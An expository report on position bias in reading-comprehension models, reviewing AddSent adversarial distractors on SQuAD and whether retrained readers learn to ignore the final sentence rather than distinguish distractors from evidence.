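# Position bias in reading-comprehension models: do they learn to ignore the final sentence?

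## The reading task, the added distractor and the question at issue

A reading-comprehension model takes a passage and a question about it, and returns an answer. In 2017 researchers showed that adding one sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it could make most models of the time answer incorrectly. Models retrained on passages with such a sentence at the end mostly resist it there, but often fail when it is moved to the front. They may have learned where the misleading sentence appears rather than how to tell it from evidence.

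In this report, a *reader* is always the model, not a person. A *distractor* is an added sentence that resembles the question or suggests a wrong answer but leaves the correct answer unchanged. The *evidence sentence* is the passage sentence that supports the correct answer.

### Answers as spans, and how F1 scores them

Most of the early experiments use *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers saw a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it in their own words and highlighted each answer in the text. Every correct answer is therefore a span, an unbroken run of words in the passage, and the model only has to pick where it starts and ends. This task is called extractive question answering.

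In one SQuAD passage, Nikola Tesla's uncles raise the money in January 1880 for him to leave Gospić for Prague, where he arrives too late to enrol at the university. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is "Prague". The sentence with the answer contains neither "city" nor "move", so a reader has to infer that leaving Gospić for Prague means moving there.

It is debatable how much of this connecting SQuAD requires. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 examples by hand and found that the question differed from the evidence sentence in wording or grammar in all of them. But their baseline, a logistic regression that scores candidate answers on features such as word matches and grammatical paths, picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, even though it often missed the exact span. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial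 Training*, conclude that most answers are in sentences structured like the question, so training rarely penalises a model for relying on that similarity.

The usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures the word overlap between the predicted and the correct answer. The scoring script, which survives in copies such as Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, first puts both answers in lower case and strips punctuation and articles. Precision is then the number of shared words divided by the length of the prediction, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the correct answer. The code on Code Climate combines them as

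F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which people disagreed between "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the short phrase is the prediction and the long one is the correct answer. Without "the", the correct answer has four words, including both words of the prediction. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale. Exact match, the stricter measure, is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the best score, then averages the scores over all questions. A model that answers "Chicago" instead of "Prague" shares no word with the correct answer and gets 0, so when distractors lower average F1, the drop roughly measures how many questions the model gets wrong because of them.

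### How AddSent builds a distractor

High F1 scores are weak evidence of comprehension if a model can usually find the answer by choosing text that resembles the question. To break the link between resemblance and correctness, Jia and Liang (2017) devised AddSent in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. The procedure turns an example with passage p, question q and answer a into (p + s, q, a), where s is a new sentence at the end of the passage. The test is fair only if s does not contradict the correct answer, and most of the procedure is meant to ensure this.

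AddSent first alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and replaces names and numbers with near neighbours in a space of word vectors, where words used in similar ways lie close together. The question about Tesla in 1880 becomes one about Tadakatsu in 1881. In another of Jia and Liang's examples, "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". A statement that answers the altered question should not answer the original one. If no word in the question changes, AddSent returns the passage as it was.

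The next step is to choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 answer types, including persons and places, and assigned one fake answer to each by hand. The fake answer for a place, such as Prague, is always Chicago. About fifty hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. The rules often produce bad English, so five crowdworkers independently repair each sentence, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer. In the Tesla example, the final distractor is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

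The distractor contains "city" and "moved" and is phrased like the question, while the evidence sentence has the right man and the right year but is phrased differently. A reader that relies on overall similarity to the question may well choose Chicago, but one that checks who moved and when has no reason to.

The safeguards appear to have worked. Jia and Liang inspected 100 of a strong model's errors and found one distractor that a person could mistake for a real answer, because AddSent had changed "Muslim" to "Islamic". People's scores on the same questions also fell far less than the models' did.

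Up to five approved sentences can remain for one question, and the choice among them affects the score. AddSent tests the model with each one and records the minimum score. AddOneSent, a variant, adds one at random without testing the model first, so its score estimates the mean over the candidates. If a model scores 100 with four of the five sentences and 0 with the fifth, AddSent gives it 0 for that question and AddOneSent gives it 80 on average. The sentence that lowers the score most at the end of a passage may not be the one that lowers it most at the front, so comparing AddSent scores for the two positions may mean comparing different sentences from the same pool.

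### The results of 2017

Jia and Liang ran the attack on 1,000 questions sampled from SQuAD's development set. They had developed it using two model designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each in a single and an ensemble version (an ensemble combines several trained copies of a model). They also tested twelve other published models to check that the attack was not specific to those four. Average F1 across all sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The table shows five of the sixteen.

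| Reader | Original passage | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Average of all sixteen | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |

AddOneSent, which adds a sentence picked at random with no knowledge of the model, lowers the average score by about 29 points, compared with 39 for AddSent. AddSent's search for the worst sentence therefore accounts for only about 10 points of the drop. The AddOneSent average is calculated from the sixteen published scores.

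The errors themselves point to the distractor. Jia and Liang looked at questions that BiDAF and Match-LSTM had answered exactly right on the original passage and then got wrong under attack. In 96.6% of these failures the new answer was a span of the added sentence. They call the weakness *overstability*: the reader treats a sentence that answers the question and a sentence that merely shares words with it as the same thing. (Image classifiers have the opposite trouble, since noise that no person can see may change their output.)

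Other counts also fit that account. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, against 21.0% of those it got wrong. The distractor also misled readers less often on short questions, because changing one content word in a short question can leave little resemblance between the two. The results for AddCommon, another variant, fit less well. It appends ten common English words without drawing on the question, yet it lowered the four BiDAF and Match-LSTM readers to an average of 46.1. Resemblance to the question is therefore enough to mislead these readers, but it is evidently not the only way to do so. However, AddCommon chooses its words by repeatedly querying the reader's answer probabilities, so it can find weaknesses that no ordinary sentence would expose.

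All of these models are long obsolete, but later ones have the same problem. Jia (2020), in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, reported that a leading model of that year still fell from 92 to 61 under the attack, when the best SQuAD system had reached 95.4 on ordinary passages. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4, a large language model, lost 14 F1 points when four paragraphs of plausible but misleading text were added to the input. That task is different and its distractors are longer, so the 14-point loss does not measure progress since Jia and Liang's 2017 tests.

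### Why the distractor came last

The argument about overstability did not require the distractor to be at the end. Jia and Liang call the decision "somewhat arbitrary" and say they could also have put the distractor at the front. They preferred the end because a paragraph's first sentence normally states its topic, and a distractor in that position would violate that expectation. They avoided the middle because a sentence inserted there can break references between the sentences around it. This can't happen at the end, where no sentence follows the distractor. In the Tesla passage, for example, the second sentence says that "he" arrived too late to enrol. If the Tadakatsu sentence came just before it, "he" would seem to be Tadakatsu.

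These are sound reasons for the design of a test, because a model that was never trained on distractors cannot have learned where they appear. The position becomes a problem when the same procedure generates the training data, because the distractor is then always the last sentence of its passage and never contains the answer. Wang and Bansal identify this as one of two superficial cues that AddSent creates. The other is the small, fixed set of fake answers, which a model can learn to reject.

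Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with a distractor added at the end. The model recovered most of its score on AddSent, but almost none when they changed both the distractor's position and the fake answers. They suspected that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

After such training, one model could compare "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" with the question and reject it because the man and the year are wrong, while another could ignore whatever sentence comes last. Both would answer "Prague" when the distractor is at the end of the passage, so no number of such passages can distinguish them. The second model has a *position shortcut*, a learned rule that uses a sentence's place in the passage, alone or with other cues, to decide whether to answer from it. A mixed rule might, for instance, reject a sentence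 only if it both resembles the question and comes last. To expose any of these rules, an experimenter needs a *position test*, which puts the same distractor in different places, keeps the question fixed and compares the answers.

Recent work still sometimes omits that test. In a student project, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained the 110-million-parameter model ELECTRA-base on a mixture of ordinary SQuAD and AddSent examples. Their best version gave exactly the right answer to 89.89% of AddSent questions and 90.73% of ordinary ones, which they describe as near-parity. They suspected that a smaller model had learned artefacts of AddSent, and responded by varying the kind of distractor, using paraphrases, swapped names, negations and altered numbers. They did not compare distractors in different places, and they do not explain how they kept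 the AddSent training examples separate from the test examples. Their scores are equally consistent with a model that can tell distractors from relevant sentences and one that ignores the last sentence.

### Position shortcut and position bias

*Position bias* means that a model's answers depend, for whatever reason, on where a sentence appears when its content is the same. Possible causes include a shortcut learned in retraining, the model's architecture and the texts it was first trained on. A position test that finds a difference therefore does not by itself show that the model learned a shortcut.

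*EXCISE* (2026) compares nine models on medical questions whose case narrative has a distracting sentence at the start, in the middle or at the end. All nine were least accurate with the distractor at the end, by 4.1 to 10.5 points. This is a clear position bias, but it is the opposite of what a rule of ignoring the last sentence would produce, since a distractor at the end would then do the least harm. *EXCISE* also tests that rule directly by blocking the last narrative sentence in every question. When the distractor was at the start or in the middle, the rule lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 9.1 points, presumably because it blocked part of the case that the model needed.

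Showing that a position effect comes from training requires changing the training and checking whether the effect changes too. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) does this for dense retrievers, which represent texts as vectors to find passages relevant to a query, rather than extracting answers. The retrievers performed best when the relevant text was near the position emphasised in their fine-tuning data, and their performance varied less with position when that data was spread evenly over positions. Architecture alone therefore did not determine the direction of the bias, although it provided the positional signals that training could use.

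By the same reasoning, if retraining on appended distractors taught BiDAF and its successors to ignore the last sentence, then moving the distractor to the front should hurt their performance much more after retraining than before it, even with the fake answers unchanged. Conversely, a model trained with distractors at the front should fail when they are at the end.

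## Retraining on appended distractors and then moving them

Jia and Liang (2017) retrained BiDAF to see whether the model could learn to resist the attack. Paying crowdworkers to repair a distractor for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the raw sentences that AddSent's rules produce, including the ungrammatical ones. They trained one BiDAF from scratch on the ordinary SQuAD examples plus these distractor examples, and a second on the ordinary examples alone as a control. The table gives their F1 scores.

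| Test set | Ordinary training data | Appended distractors added |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model gained 35.6 points on AddSent and lost only 0.7 on ordinary passages. It can't have relied mainly on bad grammar to spot the distractors, because crowdworkers had corrected the distractors' grammar in the test set.

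AddSentMod tests that success by putting the distractor at the start of the passage and taking the fake answers from a different list. For a question about a person, the fake answer is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". With these changes, the gain from retraining falls from 35.6 points to 4.9, about 14% of its original size.

AddSentMod changes both the position of the distractor and the fake answers, so the collapse in performance doesn't prove that the model learned a position shortcut. A model that had memorised AddSent's 26 stock answers and ignored position would also do well on AddSent and badly on AddSentMod. Testing the old fake answers at the front, or new ones at the end, would separate the two explanations, but Jia and Liang did neither. They take the result only as "suggesting" that the model had learned to use both cues.

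Later papers were less careful. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, cite Jia and Liang as having shown that retrained models overcome AddSent simply by ignoring the last sentence. They fine-tuned two models already trained on SQuAD, BiDAF and QANet, on a small number of AddSent examples. With BiDAF, 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap between ordinary and AddSent scores, but performance on ordinary passages fell by about 7%. They think the model likely exploited the distractor's fixed position, but they did not test this by moving it.

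Jia and Liang mixed distractor examples with all of SQuAD, and their model's performance on ordinary passages barely fell. Liu and colleagues continued training on distractor examples alone, and their model's performance fell a good deal. This difference still suggests that training only on distractor examples may teach a model to ignore the last sentence. Some ordinary passages have their answer there, so continuing to train on them discourages that rule. However, training on any narrow set of a few hundred examples might do similar damage.

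### Moving the distractor and nothing else

In 2018, Wang and Bansal made the missing comparison with test sets that move the distractor. AddSentPrepend has the same fake answers as AddSent and differs only in putting the distractor at the front instead of the end. AddSentRandom puts it at a random place. They tested a stronger version of BiDAF with an added self-attention layer and ELMo word vectors, which depend on the sentence a word appears in. This design ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018.

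They trained the model on SQuAD alone, on SQuAD with AddSent examples, and on SQuAD with examples from their own procedure, AddSentDiverse, which varies both the distractor's position and its fake answers. Distractor examples made up 20% of the data in each of the two mixtures.

| Training data | Original passages | AddSent (end) | AddSentPrepend (front) | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod (front, new fake answers) |
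|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Without distractor training (first row), the reader scored between 40 and 42 wherever the distractor stood, so neither end of the passage was harder. After training on appended distractors, the same architecture, tested on the same pool of sentences, scored 27.6 points lower with the distractor at the front than at the end. Retraining therefore caused the sensitivity to position.

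Training on AddSent raised the score by 37.1 points when the distractor was at the end of the passage and by 10.5 points when it was at the front. About 28% of the gain therefore remained after the distractor was moved.

Changing the fake answers as well as moving the distractors leaves a gain of 4.9 points, the same as in Jia and Liang's experiment, even though theirs used a weaker reader and a much larger share of distractor examples. These results separate the effects of the two changes, which Jia and Liang could not do. The gain shrinks by 32.2 points between AddSent and AddSentMod, of which 26.6 come from the change of position and 5.6 from the new fake answers. Jia and Liang seem to have been right about both cues, but position mattered far more.

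This split may depend on where the distractor sits, because Wang and Bansal changed the fake answers only at the front. At the end, a new fake answer might have little effect on a model that already discounts the last sentence, which would change the two shares. Replacing the stock answers also removed about half of the 10.5 points that survived the move, leaving about 5 points that depended on neither cue.

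The model's F1 on AddSentRandom is intermediate, at 59.03, as one would expect when some distractors land at the end by chance. Wang and Bansal found that 77.0% of the wrong answers on this set were spans inside the distractor. They treat the missing 41 points of F1 as an error rate, which would mean the model took its answer from the distractor on nearly a third of all questions. This estimate is a little loose, because F1 gives partial credit. So the distractor was still misleading the model in the same way as before, and the errors were not merely due to an unfamiliar arrangement of the passage.

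### Reversing the training place

Wang and Bansal also tested the converse, that a model trained with distractors at the front fails when they are at the end. They used four training sets that, by their description, differ only in where AddSentDiverse puts the distractor. The first row below repeats the results for the model trained without distractors, and the last column was calculated by subtracting published scores.

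| Distractor in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the front | End minus front |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.45 | 41.46 | +0.99 |
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 | −19.59 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 | +27.58 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 | +0.41 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 | −1.05 |

The sign of the difference flips with the training place. The size of this effect, which statisticians call an interaction, is the difference between the two differences:

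(79.54 − 51.96) − (60.22 − 79.81) = 27.58 + 19.59 = 47.17.

The model averages 79.7 when the distractor is at the same end of the passage in testing as in training, and 56.1 when it is at the opposite end. This 23.6-point gap is half of the interaction. The distractor's position in either phase matters much less on its own. On average, testing with it at the end is only 4.0 points easier than testing with it at the front, and training with it at the front is only 4.3 points better than training with it at the end. A general preference for openings or endings could not produce this pattern, because it would shift scores in the same direction regardless of where the distractor was in training.

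Models also fail only partly when the distractor moves to the opposite end of the passage. Training with distractors at the front raised the score at the end by 17.8 points over training without distractors, which is 46% of the gain at the front. Training with distractors at the end carried 28% of its gain over to the front. Wang and Bansal do not comment on the asymmetry. With only one published score for each combination, it could come from the questions, from the reader or partly from chance.

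### Why training in the middle helps at both ends

Unlike the other models in the table, the one trained only on distractors in the middle scored above 74 with distractors at either end, even though its training data had none in those positions.

Wang and Bansal's appendix sets out a theory of what a reader can learn from place alone. Let X be the distractor's place counted from the front of a training passage, starting at 1, and Y its place counted from the back, starting at 0 for the last sentence. Given a new passage of n sentences, a reader that has learned both distributions can rate sentence a as a likely distractor by adding

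P(X = a) + P(Y = n − a).

They call this sum a probability, but it can add up to as much as 2 over a whole passage, so it is better to treat it as a suspicion score.

Take an invented training set in which a third of the passages have three sentences, a third have five and a third have seven, always counting the distractor. For a new passage of five sentences, the formula gives these scores:

| Distractor in training | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Sentence 5 |
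|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Last | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Random | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

When the distractor is always last, Y is always 0, and nearly all the suspicion falls on the final sentence. When it is in the middle, its distance from each end varies with passage length, so the suspicion spreads over several sentences. Random placement makes the scores almost equal, as Wang and Bansal intended.

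They then tested the theory with two new training sets, one with the distractor always third from the front and the other with it always sixth. Many SQuAD paragraphs are short, and a distractor placed sixth in a paragraph of five sentences comes last. Training with the distractor sixth should therefore resemble training with it at the end, while training with it third should do so only slightly. The results matched these predictions. The model trained with the distractor third scored 75.47 when it was at the end and 72.79 when it was at the front, a difference of 2.7 points. The model trained with it sixth scored 77.73 and 64.42, a difference of 13.3 points.

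The theory predicts which end a reader will handle better, but not how well it will do there, and its prediction is wrong for a reader trained with distractors in the middle. If that reader had learned only to ignore the middle, it should do about as badly with distractors at either end as a reader with no distractor training, which scores about 42. It scored 32 points higher than that with distractors at the end and 33 higher with them at the front, so it must have learned something that works regardless of position.

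A plausible explanation is that position is a poor cue for a distractor in the middle of a passage. The first and last sentences are easy to identify in a passage of any length, so a model can reduce its training errors by learning to ignore one of them, without learning much else. Middle sentences have no fixed distance from either end and often contain the evidence, so a model that ignored them all would miss many correct answers. It has to find some other difference between the distractor and the evidence, and that difference remains when the distractor moves.

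Wang and Bansal did not test this explanation. A score of 74 with the distractor at either end rules out a rule based purely on position, but the model may not be using the difference they hoped for, a mismatch in meaning between the distractor and the question. It may recognise a generated sentence in some other way that works at any position, for example because the surrounding sentences do not take up its subject.

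### Varying the place, the fake answers and the word features

AddSentDiverse combines random placement with a large pool of fake answers. For each question, it randomly picks a fake answer from the SQuAD training answers of the same type as the correct one, so the fake answer to a question about a city is no longer always Chicago. The resulting reader scored between 76 and 77.5 on all four distractor sets. Compared with the reader trained on AddSent, it gained about 24 points on average over the three sets where the distractor could appear somewhere other than the end, and lost 2.6 points on AddSent itself.

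Because of that small loss, anyone choosing between the two readers on AddSent scores alone would have picked the one that fails when the distractor moves. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh faced a similar choice when they trained ELECTRA-base on more varied distractors and exact match on AddSent fell from 88.43% to 86.12%. They concluded that variety dilutes the training signal and that developers should prioritize larger models over more varied data. They may be right, but the score could also have fallen because the model was relying less on a shortcut, and they would have needed a position test to distinguish the two explanations.

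Most of AddSentDiverse's benefit comes from the placement. Wang and Bansal also trained a model with AddSent's fixed list of fake answers, presumably still placing the distractors at random, since they mention no other change. This model scored 77.37 on AddSentPrepend, compared with 77.45 for the model trained with varied fake answers and 51.96 for the one trained on AddSent. Varying the fake answers therefore made no measurable difference when the distractor came first and used the old fake answers. It did help on AddSentMod, which uses new ones. There the fixed-list model scored 73.65, 3.7 points lower than on AddSentPrepend, while the varied-answer model scored 77.06, only 0.4 points lower.

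*Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes a variant that inserts several distractors into a passage, each at a random place. The same narrow learning also appears when the kind of attack varies. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020), RoBERTa, a larger pretrained model, improved mostly on the one kind of misleading example it had trained on and generally got worse on other test sets. Training on all four kinds of misleading example together improved it on all four but made it slightly worse on ordinary data.

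Even after AddSentDiverse training, Wang and Bansal's model scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary passages. They attributed part of this gap to the word vectors. Antonyms occur in similar contexts and so get similar vectors, which may make it hard for the model to detect that a distractor has "foreign" where the question has "domestic". They therefore gave the model two extra signals for every word in the question and passage, indicating whether the other text contains a synonym or an antonym of that word, according to WordNet.

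| Reader | Original passages | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| The same, with word signals | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| Trained with AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| The same, with word signals | 84.49 | 78.91 |

On AddSent, the signals add 2.2 points without distractor training and 2.0 with it. These scores don't support Wang and Bansal's claim that the signals make the reader more robust only in combination with distractor training, which they explain by saying that ordinary SQuAD gives the reader too few chances to learn to use them. On ordinary passages, the signals recover the point lost through distractor training but change nothing without that training. There are no published scores for this reader with the distractor at the front.

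Most of the errors that remained on AddSent, where the distractor is appended, were ordinary reading errors. In 88 cases (63.7%), the reader also got the question wrong without any distractor. In 46 cases (33.3%), its answer was inside the distractor. These distractors were mainly ones in which AddSent had swapped a name, which a list of antonyms can't help with (WordNet has no antonym for Tesla), or faulty ones that did answer the question. Wang and Bansal did not do this count for distractors placed at the front.

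### Weak points in the comparison

Wang and Bansal recorded worst-case scores, as AddSent does, choosing the most damaging candidate sentence for each model and each test set. The sentence that produced a score of 79.55 at the end of the passage may therefore differ from the one that produced 51.96 at the front.

Choosing the worst candidate can exaggerate a difference between positions. Suppose there are five candidates, and each has an independent 5% chance of misleading the model at the end and a 20% chance at the front. The model is misled by none of the five on 0.95⁵ = 77% of questions at the end and 0.8⁵ = 33% at the front, so a 15-point difference per sentence becomes a 44-point difference in the scores. Real candidates are corrected versions of the same raw sentence and tend to succeed or fail together, so the true exaggeration is probably much smaller. Choosing the worst candidate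 also can't create a difference where none exists, because a model that responded to every sentence identically at both positions would get identical scores. The direction of Wang and Bansal's result therefore holds, but its size in ordinary use is less certain.

The reader trained on AddSent scored 79.55 and 51.96, and the reader in the "last" row scored 79.54 and 51.96. Wang and Bansal describe the "last" training set as a version of AddSentDiverse, so its fake answers should vary, whereas AddSent draws them from a fixed list. Two readers trained on such different data would be unlikely to score so nearly the same. Even the AddSentDiverse reader and the reader in the "random" row, which were apparently trained on the same kind of data, differ by 0.6 points on AddSent. The same reader probably appears in both tables, with an error in the last digit of one score.

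If so, the "last" and "first" rows differ in their fake answers as well as in where the distractor is placed. Familiarity with AddSent's stock answers should help a model whether the distractor comes first or last, so it would barely change the 27.6-point difference between the two positions. The interaction therefore probably holds, although the comparison between the rows is less clean than it looks.

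Wang and Bansal report no repeated runs or error margins. With 1,000 test questions, as in Jia and Liang's AddSent set, an average score near 50 has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling alone. Differences of 20 or 30 points are far larger than that, but the advantage of random over middle placement, 1.6 points at the end and 3.1 at the front, is too small to distinguish clearly from sampling error.

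A later replication, *Power in Numbers* (Marcus, 2024), avoids the worst-case problem by using the same single distractor at the front and at the end, whichever reader is tested. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote five distractors for each SQuAD question, and the test sets place one to five of them at either end of the passage. Without distractor training, the reader ELECTRA-Small scored 83.9 on ordinary passages and 29.3 with one appended distractor. After training on one appended distractor per passage, it scored 84.2 with the distractor at the end and 24.1 with it at the front. This drop is larger than Wang and Bansal's, and at the front the retrained reader did worse than the reader without distractor training.

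The makeup of the training data may explain the difference. Wang and Bansal's mixture was 80% ordinary passages, while every passage in Marcus's training set ended in a distractor, so a model could ignore last sentences altogether without being penalized in training. Appending a second distractor also lowered the score to 34.4, presumably because one of the two was no longer the last sentence.

Marcus also trained readers on four or five appended distractors per passage. These readers scored above 75 with zero to five distractors at the end and above 70 with two or more at the front, but below 40 with exactly one at the front. Marcus could not explain this exception. It weakens his conclusion that training on enough distractors makes a reader robust, because a single prepended sentence is the simplest position test.

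Marcus's distractors are rougher than AddSent's. He discarded outputs that contained the correct answer or came in the wrong number, but no crowdworkers checked the rest. Of 100 errors he read, 29 came from distractors that kept some of the question's nouns. One of these likened the Scottish Parliament's committees to elephants on the savannah, which is absurd but answers the question of how they compare with committees elsewhere. Such sentences lower the scores at both ends of the passage, so they can't account for the 60-point gap between them.

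Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, ran a different check, also with ELECTRA-Small. They fine-tuned it on up to 700 examples from the AddOneSent set, then shuffled all the sentences in each test passage. They tried selecting the training examples at random, selecting only those that contained a distractor, and selecting those on which the reader's F1 had varied most during earlier training, a method they call cartographic.

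| Fine-tuning examples | Appended | Shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.02 | 69.05 | 1.97 |
| 700 at random | 81.33 | 73.93 | 7.40 |
| 700 with distractors only | 82.13 | 75.73 | 6.40 |
| 500 by the cartographic method | 83.38 | 76.03 | 7.35 |

Scores on the shuffled passages rose after fine-tuning, and Chen and Tanrikulu argue from this that the improvement does not depend on the distractor's position. But fine-tuning also widened the gap between appended and shuffled passages under every method, and the cartographic method widened it as much as random selection did. The improvement carried over only partly to the shuffled passages, and the rest evidently depended on the original order.

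It is impossible to tell how much the distractor's position mattered, because shuffling also moves the evidence sentence and separates pronouns from the names they refer to. That disorder might hurt a fine-tuned model more for reasons unrelated to distractors. The averages also understate any effect on passages with distractors, since only 728 of the 1,787 test examples contain one.

### How to design a position test

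The flaws in these experiments suggest most of the requirements for a better one. The experimenter should choose one distractor for each question before testing any reader, then use it unchanged in every position and keep the other sentences in order. The experimenter should also test people with the distractor in each position, because the 2017 checks on human readers covered only the end, and a sentence at the front can change what a pronoun in the next sentence seems to refer to.

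Experiments should test every combination of training and test positions, as in Wang and Bansal's table, and should run the same tests on a reader trained without distractors. The distractor's position made no difference to their own baseline reader, but it does to others. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested a reader that first selects some sentences of the passage and then answers from those alone. This reader was trained without distractors, and its F1 on SQuAD was 77.1 without a distractor, 72.1 with an AddOneSent sentence at the end and 40.9 with the sentence at the front. If it had been retrained on appended distractors and then shown a 30-point difference between the two positions, it would have been wrong to attribute all of that difference to the retraining.

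An added sentence also lengthens the passage and shifts the sentences after it, so the test needs a control in which a harmless sentence, unrelated to the question, is added at each of the same places. Chen and colleagues used random strings of words and arbitrary sentences from Wikipedia. Across their five tasks, these lowered scores by only about 1 to 2%, averaged over the front and the end, while distractors lowered them far more. The damage therefore probably comes more from the distractor's content than from the presence of another sentence. For a position test, the control scores should be reported separately for each place, because an average could hide a large drop caused by any new first sentence.

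With a control, the damage done by the distractor at test place p, for a reader with training place t, is

C(t, p) = F1 with the control sentence at p − F1 with the distractor at p.

The effect of the training place is then

[C(last, front) − C(last, end)] − [C(first, front) − C(first, end)].

If the control sentence lowers scores equally at both ends of the passage, this equals the interaction calculated above, which was 47.17 for Wang and Bansal's models. A value near zero would mean that where the distractor was placed in training doesn't affect which end is harder, even if one end is harder for every model.

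F1 does not distinguish wrong answers by where they came from, so the experimenter should also count how often the answer is a span of the distractor. A reader that has learned to reject last sentences too broadly may miss a correct answer in the last sentence and choose a wrong span from the original passage, and F1 would treat this the same as an answer taken from the distractor. Wang and Bansal's figure of 77.0% separates the two errors for AddSentRandom, and the same count for each combination of distractor positions in training and test would have made their table much more informative. For readers that select sentences before answering, Chen and colleagues use a related measure, the share of the added text that is selected, which is zero for a fully robust reader.

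Finally, the results should be compared question by question. A model could score 42 with the distractor at either end of the passage but fail on different questions in each case, so its answers would depend on the distractor's position even though the averages matched. In Wang and Bansal's first row, neither position was harder overall for the model trained without distractors, but we can't tell from averages whether moving the distractor changed its individual answers.

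## Which rule the retrained models had learned

Jia and Liang suspected that their retrained BiDAF had learned to "ignore the last sentence", and later papers took up the phrase. Taken literally, it describes a model that never takes an answer from the last sentence of a passage, even when no distractor is there. The placement results show that retraining made models sensitive to position, but several other rules would have a similar effect. Those rules would lead to different answers on passages that most of the experiments did not include.

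### Four rules that agree on appended distractors

Suppose that the evidence sentence and any distractors resemble the question, and that nothing else in the passage does. A reader without distractor training chooses between such sentences by how closely each one matches the question, and often chooses wrongly. Retraining might have added one of these rules:

- *Never-last*: never answer from the last sentence.
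- *Earlier-wins*: if several sentences resemble the question, answer from the earliest.
- *End-loses*: if several sentences resemble the question and one of them ends the passage, reject that one.
- *Content*: compare each sentence with the question and reject any that concerns a different person, date or event.

Where a rule leaves more than one candidate, assume that the reader falls back on the closest match, as it did before retraining.

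| Rule | No distractor, answer in last sentence | One appended | One prepended | Two appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-last | Wrong | Right | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Earlier-wins | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| End-loses | Right | Right | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Content | Right | Right | Right | Right |

In the Tesla passage, where the evidence sentence comes first, all four rules lead to "Prague" when the Tadakatsu sentence is appended. If an invented sentence, "Edison moved to the city of Boston in 1879," is then added after it, never-last and end-loses both rule out Boston, but the model still has to choose between Prague and Chicago, much as it would have without retraining. Earlier-wins still leads to Prague. If the Tadakatsu sentence is at the front instead, earlier-wins leads to Chicago every time.

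The never-last and end-loses rules give different answers only when the last sentence is the only one that resembles the question. An experimenter can therefore tell them apart only on ordinary passages, which have no distractor.

### What the training data penalise

Suppose 1,000 training passages have five sentences each, with the answer equally often in each position, and a distractor is added to the end of 500 of them. In the other 500, the last sentence is the evidence sentence 100 times. The last sentence therefore resembles the question in 600 passages, and in 500 of these, or 5 in 6, it is a distractor.

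Never-last gives the right answer on all 500 passages with a distractor but the wrong one on 100 ordinary passages, so it fails on 10% of the training set. Earlier-wins and end-loses never fail, because they apply only when two sentences resemble the question, and in this training set the later of the two is always the distractor. The content rule never fails either. Training therefore penalizes never-last but doesn't favor the content rule over the two simpler rules about order and position.

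Inserting the distractor at random changes this. A five-sentence passage has six possible places for the distractor, so it comes last in 1 passage out of 6. The evidence sentence also comes last in 1 out of 6, because it must have been last originally (1/5) and the distractor must have gone somewhere else (5/6). The two are equally likely at every other position too, so among passages with a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question is the distractor half the time, regardless of its position. The earlier-wins rule is therefore right only half the time, and a model following the end-loses rule would reject the evidence as often as the distractor.

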